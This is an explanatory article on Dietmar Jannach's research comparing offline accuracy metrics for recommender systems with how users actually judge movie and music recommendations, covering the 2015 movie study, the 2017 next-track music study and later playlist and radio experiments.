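# Dietmar Jannach on how users perceive recommendations versus offline accuracy metrics

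## Offline accuracy tests and the 2015 movie study

A recommender system is software that picks items for a person from a large catalogue of movies, songs or products, usually based on what that person and others chose before. Researchers who propose a new recommendation algorithm have to show that it beats older ones, and most use accuracy scores, which measure how well the algorithm predicts choices people have already made. Users may not prefer the algorithm that scores best. Dietmar Jannach, a computer scientist, was a full professor at TU Dortmund in Germany from 2008 to 2017 and has been one at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria since 2017. From 2015 on, he and his co-authors ran user studies that compared accuracy scores with the opinions of movie viewers and music listeners. The best known is a 2017 study of playlists.

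### Testing on recorded data

The most realistic test of a recommender is an A/B test, in which a live service shows different versions to different groups of users and compares how much they click, buy or come back. This takes a working platform, many users and a good deal of engineering, and Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, describe the method as largely inaccessible to university researchers. Academics can instead run user studies, in which participants try a system or judge its output under controlled conditions. Researchers can then ask about things that logs don't record, such as trust or satisfaction. But user studies are usually small and short, and according to *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) they take much more time and money than tests on existing data.

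Most researchers therefore use offline evaluation, which tests the algorithm on recorded data without live users. Mancino and colleagues cite a 2023 count by Zangerle and Bauer in which more than 70% of published recommender studies relied on it. The share is higher in some branches of the field. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of methods that try to make a list reflect the mix of a user's past tastes, reports 88% for offline tests, 8% for user studies and only one paper with a live experiment.

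In an offline test the researcher takes a log of past behaviour, hides part of it, trains the algorithm on the rest and checks whether the algorithm predicts the hidden part. Suppose a playlist has five tracks, A to E. The researcher removes E (the hidden track), gives the algorithm A to D and asks for five tracks that might come next. The algorithm returns P, Q, E, R and S, with the hidden track in third place. The usual measures score this as follows:

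- Hit rate is the share of test cases in which the hidden item appears in the algorithm's short list. This playlist is a hit. If 300 playlists out of 1,000 are hits, the hit rate is 0.3.
- Precision is the share of recommended items that are correct, here one in five, or 0.2.
- Recall is the share of correct items that the algorithm recommended, here one out of one, or 1. With one hidden item per playlist, average recall and hit rate are the same number. If the researcher had hidden D as well, recall for this list would be 0.5.
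- Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the position at which the correct item appears. This playlist contributes 1/3. It would contribute 1 if E had come first, and 0 if E were missing.

Some algorithms predict ratings, and for these researchers use the root mean squared error (RMSE), for which lower is better. If an algorithm predicts that a viewer will give a movie 4.5 stars and the viewer gives it 3, the error is 1.5. RMSE squares each error, averages the squares and takes the root:

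RMSE = √( (1/n) · Σ (predicted − actual)² )

For this one rating, the RMSE is 1.5. With a second rating that is off by 0.5, it is √((2.25 + 0.25)/2), or about 1.12. This is higher than the plain average of the two errors, which is 1, because squaring gives large errors extra weight.

The ranking measures come from information retrieval, the study of search engines, where assessors can label documents as relevant or irrelevant to a query. But only the user can say whether a recommendation suits them, so recommender researchers use test data from the users themselves instead of assessors' labels, as the primer *Recommender Systems* (2023) explains.

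These tests assume, as Mancino and colleagues state outright, that an algorithm that better predicts the hidden data also gives better recommendations. The invented playlist shows how this assumption could fail. Track P may have suited the playlist better than E, but P isn't in the log, so it is scored as a mistake. Tian (2020), in *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results*, simulated such gaps and found that they distort the common measures. In some cases a list of popular items scored higher than a perfect personalised recommender.

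### The experiment on Mechanical Turk

In *Item Familiarity as a Possible Confounding Factor in User-Centric Recommender Systems Evaluation*, Jannach, Lerche and Jugovac (2015) asked people to judge movie recommendations so that their opinions could be compared with the scores. They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them $1.50 each. Participants first rated at least 15 movies they had seen. They were then shown ten recommendations with plot summaries, cast lists and trailers, and for each movie they gave a rating and said whether they already knew it. Finally, they answered questions about the list as a whole, including how well it matched their general preferences on a scale from 1 to 10.

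Pilot tests had shown that many workers on the platform answered carelessly, so the researchers set traps. About one in five of the titles on offer in the first step did not exist, and anyone who rated one was out. So was anyone who rated movies in under a second or contradicted themselves in the questionnaire. Of 175 participants, 96 remained. Each of them saw the output of one algorithm, assigned at random, which left about 20 people for each of the five:

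- PopRank shows everyone the movies with the most ratings in the dataset, with no personalisation at all.
- BPR (Bayesian Personalized Ranking) learns to put items in order from records of what people did, without predicting star ratings, and leans heavily towards popular movies.
- Funk-SVD describes every user and every movie by a set of numbers learned from past ratings, and combines the two sets to predict a rating.
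- SlopeOne predicts a rating from the average difference between the ratings that other people gave to pairs of movies.
- The content-based method looks for movies whose descriptions resemble those of movies the user liked.

The algorithms learned from 400,000 ratings on MovieLens, a movie-rating site whose data researchers use widely. On these recorded ratings, Funk-SVD had the lowest RMSE and the highest precision, 0.69. SlopeOne had a precision of 0.68 and BPR 0.64, while PopRank and the content-based method both scored 0.62.

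The participants nearly reversed that order. They judged PopRank, which had ignored their ratings altogether, the best match to their personal taste. BPR came second and the content-based method third, while Funk-SVD and SlopeOne scored significantly lower than both PopRank and BPR. The ratings for individual movies produced the same ranking. When the researchers recomputed precision from these ratings, PopRank had 0.74, Funk-SVD 0.47 and SlopeOne 0.23. Participants even found the connection between their own preferences and PopRank's list "mostly obvious", although the algorithm had made no use of their preferences. (Their impressions of how diverse a list was also fitted poorly with a standard diversity formula.)

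The lists differed a great deal in how well known their movies were. Participants already knew 94% of the movies from PopRank and BPR, among them *Star Wars* and *Jurassic Park*. For the three methods that predict ratings, Jannach and colleagues could split the errors by whether the participant knew the movie:

| Algorithm | RMSE, offline | RMSE, seen movies | RMSE, unseen movies | Recommended movies already seen |
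|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funk-SVD | 1.65 | 1.99 | 4.55 | 52% |
| SlopeOne | 1.72 | 2.59 | 4.45 | 27% |
| Content-based | 1.92 | 1.87 | 2.90 | 74% |

These errors are almost certainly on a ten-point scale. Participants rated in half-star steps up to five stars, which gives ten steps, and the article lists average MovieLens ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. In a companion paper, *What recommenders recommend*, Jannach, Lerche and colleagues (2015) tested Funk-SVD and SlopeOne on a MovieLens sample of about the same size and found errors of 0.809 and 0.855 on a scale from 1 to 5, roughly half the offline figures in the table. An error of 1.65 is then about 0.8 of a star, and an error of 4.55 about 2.3 stars. In *Item Familiarity Effects in User-Centric Evaluations of Recommender Systems*, a conference poster on the same experiment, Jannach, Lerche and Jugovac attributed the high values to participants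 having rated only 15 movies. That may have raised the errors in the survey, but it cannot explain the offline errors, because the offline tests involved no participants.

For movies that the participants knew, the offline error predicted the error in the study fairly well for every method except SlopeOne. Funk-SVD did somewhat worse than it had offline, and the content-based method did slightly better. For movies they did not know, Funk-SVD's error more than doubled, because it predicted high ratings and the participants gave low ones.

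### A failure of the scores or of the questionnaire

The results may mean that offline accuracy fails to predict satisfaction. Recorded ratings come from people who had chosen to watch a movie, so an algorithm can predict those ratings well and still be poor at finding new movies a person will want. The movies recommended by Funk-SVD and SlopeOne had average MovieLens ratings of 8.44 and 8.46 out of 10, compared with 8.28 for PopRank's. But an obscure movie may have a high average because its small audience sought it out, and the algorithms may have overestimated its appeal to everyone else.

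How badly the offline scores failed depends on how precision is calculated. In the companion paper, Jannach and colleagues calculated it in two ways. When they ranked only movies that the user had rated in the hidden data, Funk-SVD came first with 0.426, against 0.367 for BPR and 0.353 for PopRank. When they ranked the whole catalogue and counted every movie without a known rating as a miss, BPR led with 0.129, PopRank had 0.083 and Funk-SVD 0.071. The offline precision values in the Mechanical Turk study, all above 0.6, seem to come from the first method. With the second, BPR and PopRank would probably have beaten Funk-SVD offline too, as they did with participants. The offline and participant rankings would still have agreed only partly, because the content-based method came third with participants but scored lowest of the five on this measure. Counting unrated movies as misses is also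 the kind of practice that, according to Tian, can unfairly favour popular items.

The results may also reflect participants' inability to judge movies they had not seen. The poster suggests that the effort of assessing unknown movies may make people think less of the whole system, and that guesses based on a plot summary or trailer may poorly predict what they would think after watching. The rating times are consistent with the first explanation. Participants took an average of 75 seconds to rate PopRank's ten movies, 211 for Funk-SVD's and 316 for SlopeOne's. However, they found the system easy to use with every algorithm, although Funk-SVD and SlopeOne scored slightly lower on this than PopRank. Nobody watched the recommended movies afterwards, so Funk-SVD may have been right about some that participants rated poorly.

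Loepp, Donkers and colleagues later tested whether trying an item changes people's opinion of it, in *Impact of Item Consumption on Assessment of Recommendations in User Studies* (2018). In one experiment, 21 people rated five recommended songs from the title, artist and album cover, then listened and rated them again. The average rating rose by 0.59 on a five-point scale. In a second experiment, 21 people rated three short movies before and after watching them, and the average barely changed. They first rated the movies from a newspaper writer's descriptions, which many found a good guide. The Mechanical Turk participants had summaries and trailers, so their position was closer to that of the movie group. This is only weak evidence against the idea that they could not judge their recommendations, because short movies picked by a newspaper are probably easier to judge than the obscure titles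 that SlopeOne recommended.

### Familiarity as a possible confounding factor

Jannach and colleagues took the experiment mainly as a warning about user studies. Across participants, the share of known movies in a list had a rank correlation of 0.68 with perceived accuracy, meaning how well participants said the list matched their preferences (1 would mean that the two always rise together, 0 that they are unrelated). The correlation was 0.60 with the average rating, 0.55 with willingness to recommend the system to a friend, and 0.40 with the intention to use it again. This tendency to rate known items more highly is called the familiarity effect.

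A confounding factor varies along with the thing under study and also influences the outcome, which makes the two influences hard to separate. In this study, the share of familiar movies in the list ranged from 27% to 94% depending on the algorithm. If people rate movies they know more highly regardless of where the recommendation came from, then comparing two algorithms partly compares how many famous movies each one shows. Researchers may conclude that an algorithm matches people's tastes well when it has only listed blockbusters. Jannach and colleagues point out that such recommendations may be of little practical value to the customer or the business. They thought the same problem might affect earlier experiments, including a 2014 study by Ekstrand and colleagues in which novelty had a strong negative effect on satisfaction.

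The researchers called familiarity a possible confounding factor because their data could not establish the cause. They assigned participants to algorithms at random, so it is reasonable to credit the lists for the differences between the groups, but they did not randomize how many of the movies each participant knew. People tend to watch what they expect to enjoy, and about 90% of these participants considered themselves knowledgeable about movies, so a title they did not know may often have been one they had passed over. Popular movies may also be better liked. Even among movies that participants had seen, precision was 0.76 for PopRank, 0.70 for Funk-SVD and 0.48 for SlopeOne, so familiarity alone does not account for the differences.

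Groups of 20 people are too small to separate these explanations. PopRank's precision of 0.42 on unseen movies is based on roughly a dozen ratings, because its users already knew nearly every movie it showed them. A proper test would vary the share of familiar movies while keeping the algorithm the same. Jannach and colleagues described their study as preliminary, made no claim about causation, and asked for experiments with more participants and with people from outside Mechanical Turk.

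Evidence from other studies is mixed. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a 2014 user study by Cremonesi and colleagues in which an unpersonalised list of popular items also gave the highest average satisfaction, at least during low season. In the song experiment by Loepp and colleagues, people who knew more of the songs were more satisfied before listening (a correlation of 0.46). In a separate group that answered only after listening, people who knew more of the songs were less satisfied (−0.57). This is consistent with familiarity mostly helping people who have to judge an item without trying it, although the correlation stayed positive among those who had already rated the songs once. In another music study, Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues promoted less popular items. Their listeners knew fewer of the recommendations but were no less satisfied, and the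 sense of discovering something new could raise their satisfaction.

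## The 2017 study of next-track music recommendations

Music services often choose the next track automatically, and it has to suit the ones before it. Researchers call this task next-track recommendation. They usually test algorithms offline by hiding the last track of playlists that music fans made by hand. The test is useful only if people other than the playlist's creator also find the hidden track suitable. In *User Perception of Next-Track Music Recommendations*, Kamehkhosh and Jannach (2017) checked this by having 277 listeners rate hidden tracks alongside the recommendations of three algorithms. The study is part of Kamehkhosh's dissertation, *Advances in next-track music recommendation* (2017), which Jannach supervised.

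### Earlier offline results

Jannach's group had already tested all three methods offline:

- kNN (k nearest neighbours) looks for past playlists that share tracks with the current one and recommends other tracks from them.
- kNN+X combines kNN with a score for how well a track matches the playlist in some respect X, such as genre or tempo.
- CAGH ("Collocated Artists – Greatest Hits") recommends popular tracks by the artists in the playlist and by artists who often appear alongside them.

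Bonnin and Jannach (2013), in *Evaluating the Quality of Playlists Based on Hand-Crafted Samples*, proposed CAGH as a simple baseline. Every method they tested had a low hit rate on short lists. On lists of up to 1,000 tracks or more, CAGH beat the others on two of three playlist collections. They used such long lists, and called the hit rate a lower bound on accuracy, because hundreds of tracks may suit a playlist but only the hidden one counts as correct. Their 2014 survey found that kNN had the highest hit rate on short lists in every dataset. CAGH was competitive and beat kNN on very long lists.

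Jannach, Lerche and Kamehkhosh (2015), in *Beyond "Hitting the Hits"*, then tried to improve on kNN by adding other information. Each method recommended 100 tracks for playlists from three music sites. The table gives the hit rate, with the MRR in brackets:

| Method | Last.fm | Art of the Mix | 8tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGH | 0.334 (0.059) | 0.081 (0.009) | 0.061 (0.007) |
| kNN | 0.324 (0.067) | 0.095 (0.010) | 0.087 (0.007) |
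| kNN with tempo | 0.325 (0.067) | 0.099 (0.010) | 0.085 (0.007) |
| Best combination with kNN | 0.359 (0.102) | 0.130 (0.022) | 0.102 (0.009) |

CAGH beat kNN only on Last.fm, where many playlists contain just a few artists. The best combination used the tags that Last.fm users had attached to tracks, the user's other playlists and a rule for playlists by a single artist. It was significantly more accurate than kNN on all three sites. Adding tempo made no significant difference on any of them.

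In *Biases in Automated Music Playlist Generation*, Jannach, Kamehkhosh and Bonnin (2016) hid the second half of each playlist instead of one track. An improved version of the 2015 combination found the most hidden tracks, but CAGH was competitive at finding the right artists, genres and tags. They also tested The Echo Nest, a commercial service that they assumed had been refined through years of A/B tests. It had the lowest precision on all three sites. Its owners may have aimed for something other than precision, but the service also chose from more than 35 million tracks, which makes any particular one harder to find. Jannach and colleagues concluded that only user studies could show whether listeners would notice such differences.

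### How the methods score a track

To rank the candidates for the next track, each method gives every candidate t a score based on the tracks played so far, the history h. The kNN score adds up the similarities between the history and the past playlists that contain t:

score_kNN(h, t) = Σ sim(h, n), over all neighbour playlists n that contain t

sim(h, n) = shared tracks / √(tracks in h × tracks in n)

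Only the 300 most similar playlists count as neighbours. Suppose the history has four tracks. It shares three of them with a nine-track playlist, which gives a similarity of 3/√36, or 0.5. It shares two with a 16-track playlist, which gives 2/√64, or 0.25. If these are the only neighbours, a track in both playlists scores 0.75, and a track in only the nine-track playlist scores 0.5.

CAGH uses artists and popularity instead:

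score_CAGH(h, t) = Σ sim(artist of t, b) × count(t), over all artists b in h

Here count(t) is the number of times the track occurs in the data, and the similarity of two artists is the number of playlists in which they appear together. A track that occurs 200 times therefore scores ten times as high as a track by the same artist that occurs 20 times. In the 2013 version, Bonnin and Jannach adjusted the similarity for the number of playlists each artist appears in. The 2017 version uses the raw count, which probably favours popular artists even more.

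The third formula is a weighted sum:

score_kNN+X(h, t) = α × score_kNN(h, t) + (1 − α) × score_X(h, t)

For topic, score_X compares a track's tags with the average tags of the history, and for genre it does the same with the genres of the artists. The mood score relies on an analysis of the lyrics. For tempo and energy, the score comes from a bell curve centred on the average of the history:

score_X(h, t) = 1/(σ√(2π)) × e^(−(f − μ)² / (2σ²))

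In this formula, f is the candidate's tempo, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the tempos in the history. The curve is narrower and taller when the tempos in the history vary less.

Kamehkhosh and Jannach chose the value of α that gave the best hit rate on the training data, which was 0.3 for topic and tempo, and 0.7 for genre, mood and energy. The tempo score therefore had a weight of 0.7, which can reverse the order in the example. Suppose the history averages 125 beats per minute with a standard deviation of 2. The track with the higher kNN score has a tempo of 75 beats per minute, so its tempo score is practically zero and its total is 0.3 × 0.75, or about 0.23. The other track has a tempo of exactly 125 and a tempo score of about 0.20, so it ranks higher, with a total of 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.29.

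The lead may have been larger in practice. In a related offline study, *Leveraging Multi-Dimensional User Models for Personalized Next-Track Music Recommendation* (2017), Jannach, Kamehkhosh and Lerche rescaled all scores to between 0 and 1 before adding them. If the highest kNN score and the highest tempo score in the example both become 1, the second track leads by 0.9 to 0.3.

### The listening experiment

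The researchers chose five playlists from Last.fm, Art of the Mix and 8tracks, each homogeneous in one respect and as varied as possible in the others:

- Topic: Christmas pop songs from the 1970s and 1980s.
- Genre: soul.
- Mood: romantic songs.
- Tempo: tracks at an average of 125 beats per minute, with a standard deviation of 2.
- Energy: tracks with an average energy of 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, as calculated by The Echo Nest from loudness and other features.

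No playlist contained two tracks by the same artist, and the researchers generally avoided very popular music. They kept the first five tracks of each playlist and hid the fifth.

Participants listened to 30-second excerpts of the four remaining tracks and said how similar the tracks were in topic, genre, mood, tempo and energy. They then heard excerpts of four possible continuations in random order. One was the hidden track, and the other three were recommendations from kNN, kNN+X and CAGH. Participants rated how well each continuation suited the playlist, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (perfectly). They also said whether they liked each one and whether they already knew the track or the artist.

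The researchers hid all titles and artists' names from listeners, which may have affected the comparison. They mention a 2009 study by Barrington and colleagues, which found that Apple's Genius recommender was far better than a method based on similar artists when listeners saw no names, but slightly worse when they did. CAGH also relies on similar artists, so it might have done better if listeners had seen the names.

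The 277 participants completed 300 trials, 60 for each playlist. Most were students, 43% came from Germany and 40% from Brazil, and 83% were between 20 and 40 years old. Unlike the workers in the 2015 movie study, they were unpaid volunteers. They seem to have taken the task seriously, since a trial took about ten minutes and they listened, on average, to 26 of the 30 seconds of each recommended track.

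### How participants ranked the tracks

Kamehkhosh and Jannach compared rankings instead of average ratings, because the difference between ratings of 2 and 3 may not equal the difference between 6 and 7. They counted how often each method won a trial. To win, a track had to be rated above 4 and higher than the other three, so that the best of four poor choices didn't count. About 10% of trials had no clear winner.

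They also used the Borda count, a voting method that takes the whole ranking into account. With four options, the highest-rated gets three points, the second gets two, the third gets one and the last gets zero. If a participant rates the hidden track 6, CAGH's track 5, kNN+X's 3 and kNN's 2, the tracks receive 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. The researchers then added up the points from all trials.

The researchers calculated both measures for all tracks, and again for "novel tracks", meaning trials in which the participant knew neither the winning track nor its artist:

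| Continuation | Ranked first, all tracks | Ranked first, novel tracks | Borda score, all tracks | Borda score, novel tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGH | 46% | 32% | 649 | 403 |
| Hidden track | 41% | 43% | 645 | 580 |
| kNN+X | 30% | 36% | 594 | 631 |
| kNN | 25% | 19% | 520 | 477 |

The percentages add up to 142% for all tracks and 130% for novel tracks, although each trial should have at most one winner. The Borda scores are also too high. A ranking without ties distributes six points, so 300 trials should yield 1,800 points, but the scores for all tracks add up to 2,408. Kamehkhosh and Jannach do not explain this. They may have given tied tracks full credit, although their rule for winners excludes ties, or two methods may sometimes have recommended the same track. The table is therefore more reliable for the order of the methods than for the size of the gaps between them.

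Over all tracks, CAGH and the hidden track did about equally well, and the small difference between them was not statistically significant. Listeners who had never seen the playlist thus often agreed with its creator about what should come next, but they found a popular track by a similar artist about as suitable.

kNN+X did significantly better than kNN on both measures, for all tracks and for novel ones. The advantage was clearest for the topic and genre playlists. For the tempo playlist, however, participants gave kNN+X a lower average rank than kNN and CAGH, whose recommendations ran at about 75 beats per minute instead of 125. They had not simply missed the theme, since 68% of them identified tempo as what the tracks had most in common. Kamehkhosh and Jannach found this unexpected and suggested that a consistent tempo may matter less to listeners than, for example, similar artists.

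The 2017 result is less surprising given the 2015 offline results, in which adding tempo to kNN barely changed the hit rate. In the 2015 paper, Jannach and colleagues also reordered their best recommendations to match the playlist's tempo, and the hit rate on Art of the Mix fell by 6%. The people who made those playlists apparently didn't care much about tempo either. But the 2017 result comes from a single playlist, and participants may just have disliked the one track that kNN+X picked for it.

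### Known and unknown tracks

CAGH's Borda score dropped from the highest of the four to the lowest when the researchers counted only trials with novel tracks. Participants knew CAGH's track or its artist in almost half of all trials, whereas kNN+X's recommendation was completely unknown to them in about 90%. Kamehkhosh and Jannach took this as a sign of the familiarity effect that Jannach had seen with movies, and thought their main results might slightly overestimate CAGH.

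The way they selected the trials weakens this conclusion. They kept a trial only if the winning track was unknown, which penalises the method that recommends the most familiar tracks, even if familiarity had no influence on the ratings. Out of 100 trials with a winner, CAGH won 46. If familiarity made no difference, almost half of these wins would still involve a known track or artist, so about 24 would remain after the selection. About 70 of the 100 trials remain in total, so CAGH's share would fall to 34%, close to the 32% in the table. The same calculation for kNN+X gives 39%, compared with an actual 36%. These estimates are rough because the percentages add up to more than 100, but they suggest that the selection alone could explain most of the change in wins.

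The Borda scores for novel tracks come from the same selection of trials. The researchers also used a variant of the method designed for incomplete rankings, so these scores are not directly comparable with those for all tracks. A better test would compare ratings of the same track from people who knew it and people who did not. Kamehkhosh and Jannach had the data for this comparison but did not report it.

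Participants distinguished between liking a track and finding it suitable. They liked about 60% of CAGH's recommendations and about 40% of the other tracks, including the hidden ones, but they rated the hidden tracks about as suitable as CAGH's.

### Agreement with the offline results

Kamehkhosh and Jannach interpreted these results largely as support for offline evaluation, although they could also be read, like those of the movie study, as a case of users disagreeing with accuracy scores. They wrote that several offline findings had held up with listeners, that hand-made playlists are a reasonable gold standard, and that the hit rate "can be one suitable proxy measure" for comparing algorithms. (A proxy is something researchers measure because the thing they care about is harder to measure.) Jannach, Kamehkhosh and Bonnin (2019), in a chapter of *Music Recommendations*, again cited the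 study as support for using hand-made playlists and mentioned familiarity effects as a limitation of user studies.

The comparison between kNN and kNN+X gives the strongest support for offline accuracy metrics. Adding information to kNN had improved its offline accuracy, and it also improved participants' ratings. However, the most accurate offline combination had used people's other playlists, which the researchers did not have for their participants. They tested a simpler version and seem to have matched X to each playlist's known theme, which a real service would have to infer.

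Participants' responses to CAGH matched the offline results less closely. Offline, kNN had done better than CAGH on short lists, but participants preferred CAGH when all tracks were counted. For novel tracks, the Borda order matched the offline order (kNN+X, kNN, CAGH), but CAGH still won more trials than kNN, by 32% to 19%. The selection of trials also put CAGH at a disadvantage, so the matching Borda order is weak evidence that the offline ranking was right.

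The offline ranking came from earlier papers. Kamehkhosh and Jannach did not report how well the algorithms predicted the hidden tracks of these five playlists, so nobody can compare the two rankings on the same material. CAGH would probably have predicted the hidden tracks poorly. No artist appeared twice in a playlist, so it could not have found the right song by suggesting another one by an artist already on the list. If so, the gap between listeners' judgments of CAGH and its offline accuracy was wider than the published comparison suggests.

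CAGH's success also points to a weakness that the hit rate has even when the playlists are good. The study supports treating the hidden track as a good answer, but participants found CAGH's tracks about as good, and an offline test would have counted them as mistakes unless they were the hidden tracks.

Kamehkhosh and Jannach considered CAGH a "safe" choice, particularly for new users about whom a service has little information. They thought it less suitable for services meant to help people discover music.

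They acknowledged several limits. Participants heard only short excerpts, which may be why many missed the romantic theme of the mood playlist. 40% thought its tracks were most alike in topic, and about 30% chose mood. Most participants were students, and the results may not apply to other listeners or genres. The choice of playlists may also have influenced the results. This problem is probably more serious than the 300 trials suggest. None of the algorithms used information about the participant, so each presumably recommended the same track to all 60 people who heard a playlist. If so, each algorithm was judged on only five recommendations, and one lucky or unlucky pick could have changed its ranking.

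The researchers also noted that people may behave differently in an experiment than when they listen to music normally. Participants could take part online whenever they liked, but they still had to rate isolated excerpts. For *User-Centric Evaluation of Session-Based Recommendations for an Automated Radio Station* (2019), Ludewig and Jannach used a working online radio station instead.

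## Studies of listeners using a working system, 2018 and 2019

Before the radio study, Jannach and his co-authors ran two experiments in which people built playlists, some with suggestions from a recommender and some without. Neither experiment compared accuracy scores with participants' opinions, but both are relevant to the scores because offline tests treat human-made playlists as the correct answer, and services such as Spotify suggest tracks to people while they are making those playlists.

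### Building playlists with recommendations

In *How Automated Recommendations Affect the Playlist Creation Behavior of Users*, Kamehkhosh, Jannach and Bonnin (2018) asked 123 people to choose a theme, such as a road trip or a dance party, and make a playlist of at least six tracks for it. Everyone could search for music. Seventy of them, chosen at random, also saw 20 recommendations from Spotify, which changed whenever they added a track. Of these 70, 49% used at least one recommendation, and recommendations made up 38% of the tracks in their playlists.

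Kamehkhosh, Bonnin and Jannach (2019), in *Effects of recommendations on the playlist creation behavior of users*, repeated the experiment with 270 people, half of whom saw recommendations. Ten of the 20 suggestions now came from Spotify and ten from a greatest-hits method much like CAGH. Of the people who saw recommendations, 67% used at least one, and those who did took 39% of their tracks from the list. Two thirds of those tracks came from the greatest-hits method, which fits CAGH's success with listeners in 2017.

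Both papers argue that recommendations also influence people who use none of them. In 2019, 27 participants looked at the recommendations but used none, and ten of them (37%) said the list had influenced their choices. The artists in this group's playlists and recommendations overlapped by 74% on average, compared with 34% in 2018.

The overlap is weak evidence of influence. The recommender responded to the tracks already in the playlist, so it would have suggested similar artists even to someone who didn't look at the list. In the 2019 study, the greatest-hits method also recommended artists already in the playlist, which guarantees some overlap. A fair comparison would calculate what the recommender would have shown the people who saw no list, and how much the artists in their playlists overlapped with those recommendations. Neither paper reports this.

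The 2018 popularity data don't show much influence on participants who ignored the recommendations either. Their tracks had an average popularity of 55.7 on Spotify's scale from 0 to 100, against 54.3 in the group without recommendations. Participants who used the recommendations chose less popular tracks, averaging 50.7, but they may have differed from the others to begin with. All participants who saw recommendations averaged about 53.3 if each person counts equally, one point below the group that saw none.

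Direct adoption of recommendations is a larger problem for offline tests. In 2019, Kamehkhosh and colleagues found that, among everyone who saw recommendations, playlists contained an average of 2.4 recommended tracks, or roughly a quarter of the total. If a researcher hid a track from such a playlist and treated it as the creator's own choice, it would often be one that another algorithm had suggested. The creator still had to find it suitable, so this does not contradict the 2017 finding that other listeners approve of hidden tracks. But an algorithm that resembles the service's own recommender would have an unfair advantage, because the creator had seen similar suggestions and might never have come across equally good alternatives.

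Listening logs can have the same problem. Ludewig, Mauro and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Session-Based Recommendation Algorithms*, warn that logs from Last.fm may partly record what the site's automatic radio played. An algorithm could then score well by reconstructing the radio's logic.

### The radio experiment

Ludewig and Jannach built their radio station to test session-based recommendation, in which an algorithm uses only what happens in the current session. In their earlier offline tests, simple methods for this task had often done at least as well as a complex neural network, and they wanted to know whether listeners would judge the methods similarly.

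Participants searched for a track they liked, and the station played 30-second excerpts of further tracks. They could skip a track or press a "thumbs up" button, and either action updated the queue. For each track, they said whether they knew it, how well it matched the tracks they had liked so far, and how much they liked it in general. After at least 15 tracks, they answered 11 questions about the station on a scale from 1 to 7.

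The researchers recruited 316 people on Mechanical Turk and kept the 250 who passed an attention check, 50 for each of five methods. Nearly 80% were from the United States. Participants chose their own starting tracks, so each method had to continue many different sessions, a clear improvement on the five fixed playlists of the 2017 study.

Four of the methods learned from the Million Playlist Dataset, a collection of playlists that Spotify released for research:

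- Association rules count how often two tracks appear in the same playlist. If 60 playlists contain both the current track and track A, and 20 contain both the current track and track B, A ranks above B. The method ignores everything the listener heard before the current track.
- s-knn is kNN applied to the whole session. It used 500 neighbours and lowered the scores of very popular tracks.
- gru4rec is a recurrent neural network. It reads the session one track at a time and keeps a set of numbers that summarises what it has read so far. After each track it updates these numbers and uses them to score every candidate for the next position. Components called gated recurrent units control how much of the earlier information it keeps.
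- CAGH again recommended popular tracks by similar artists.

The fifth group heard recommendations that the station requested from Spotify in real time. Spotify does not disclose how it generates them. Ludewig and Jannach removed any track missing from the dataset, so that all five methods drew on the same catalogue. They also rearranged every queue to prevent an artist from recurring within the next three tracks.

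### Offline scores and listeners' answers

For the offline test, the researchers went through the first 15 tracks of recorded playlists. At each step, they gave an algorithm the tracks so far, and it recommended five more. They calculated precision and recall by comparing these five with the tracks that followed in the playlist, and hit rate and MRR by comparing them with only the next track.

The two pairs of measures can therefore rank algorithms differently. Suppose the playlist continues with tracks F, G, H and I. An algorithm that recommends G, H, I and two wrong tracks has a precision of 0.6 but scores 0 on hit rate and MRR. One that recommends F first and then four wrong tracks has a precision of 0.2 but scores 1 on both.

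The table combines these scores with listeners' responses. The answers about the station are averages from the later article by Ludewig and colleagues, which reports the same experiment in more detail.

| | s-knn | CAGH | gru4rec | Association rules | Spotify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline precision | 0.271 | 0.172 | 0.161 | 0.234 | 0.009 |
| Offline recall | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.037 | 0.001 |
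| Offline hit rate | 0.137 | 0.052 | 0.151 | 0.135 | 0.002 |
| Offline MRR | 0.077 | 0.026 | 0.096 | 0.081 | 0.001 |
| "Likes" per user | 5.63 | 5.38 | 5.36 | 6.48 | 4.48 |
| Track matches the playlist (1–7) | 5.31 | 5.15 | 4.61 | 4.06 | 4.72 |
| Liked the track in general (1–7) | 4.94 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 4.34 | 4.69 |
| Liked the station (1–7) | 5.98 | 5.80 | 5.22 | 4.78 | 5.37 |
| Discovered unknown tracks they liked (1–7) | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.04 | 4.29 | 5.22 |
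| Would use the system again (1–7) | 6.20 | 6.00 | 5.39 | 5.24 | 6.04 |

s-knn had the highest precision and recall, and its station was the best liked. Participants liked it significantly more than the stations based on gru4rec, association rules and Spotify. CAGH came a close second with listeners despite a mediocre precision and a very low hit rate.

gru4rec was the best at predicting the exact next track, but this did not translate into a better station. Participants liked its individual tracks exactly as much as those of s-knn. They thought the tracks fitted together less well, however, and liked the station less. A playlist's creator may have had no strong reason to put one suitable track before another, in which case predicting the exact order is of little use to a listener. The playlist-building experiment from 2019 offers some support for this. Its participants ranked the order of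 tracks only fourth among seven criteria for a good playlist, behind consistent musical features, a variety of artists and fitting lyrics, although about a third of them did rearrange their tracks.

Ludewig and Jannach concluded that precision and recall corresponded better to listeners' opinions than hit rate and MRR did. They did not calculate correlations, but anyone can do so from their figures. Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of the same n methods:

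ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a method's two ranks. By how well their tracks matched the playlist, the order was s-knn, CAGH, Spotify, gru4rec, association rules. By precision it was s-knn, association rules, CAGH, gru4rec, Spotify. The differences are 0 for s-knn, 1 for CAGH, 2 for Spotify, 0 for gru4rec and 3 for association rules. Their squares add up to 14, so the correlation is 1 − 84/120, or 0.3. The same calculation gives the other values:

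| Offline measure | Correlation with match ratings, all five methods | Without Spotify |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Recall | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Hit rate | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| MRR | −0.5 | −0.6 |

The ratings for the station as a whole put the methods in the same order as the match ratings, so they produce identical correlations.

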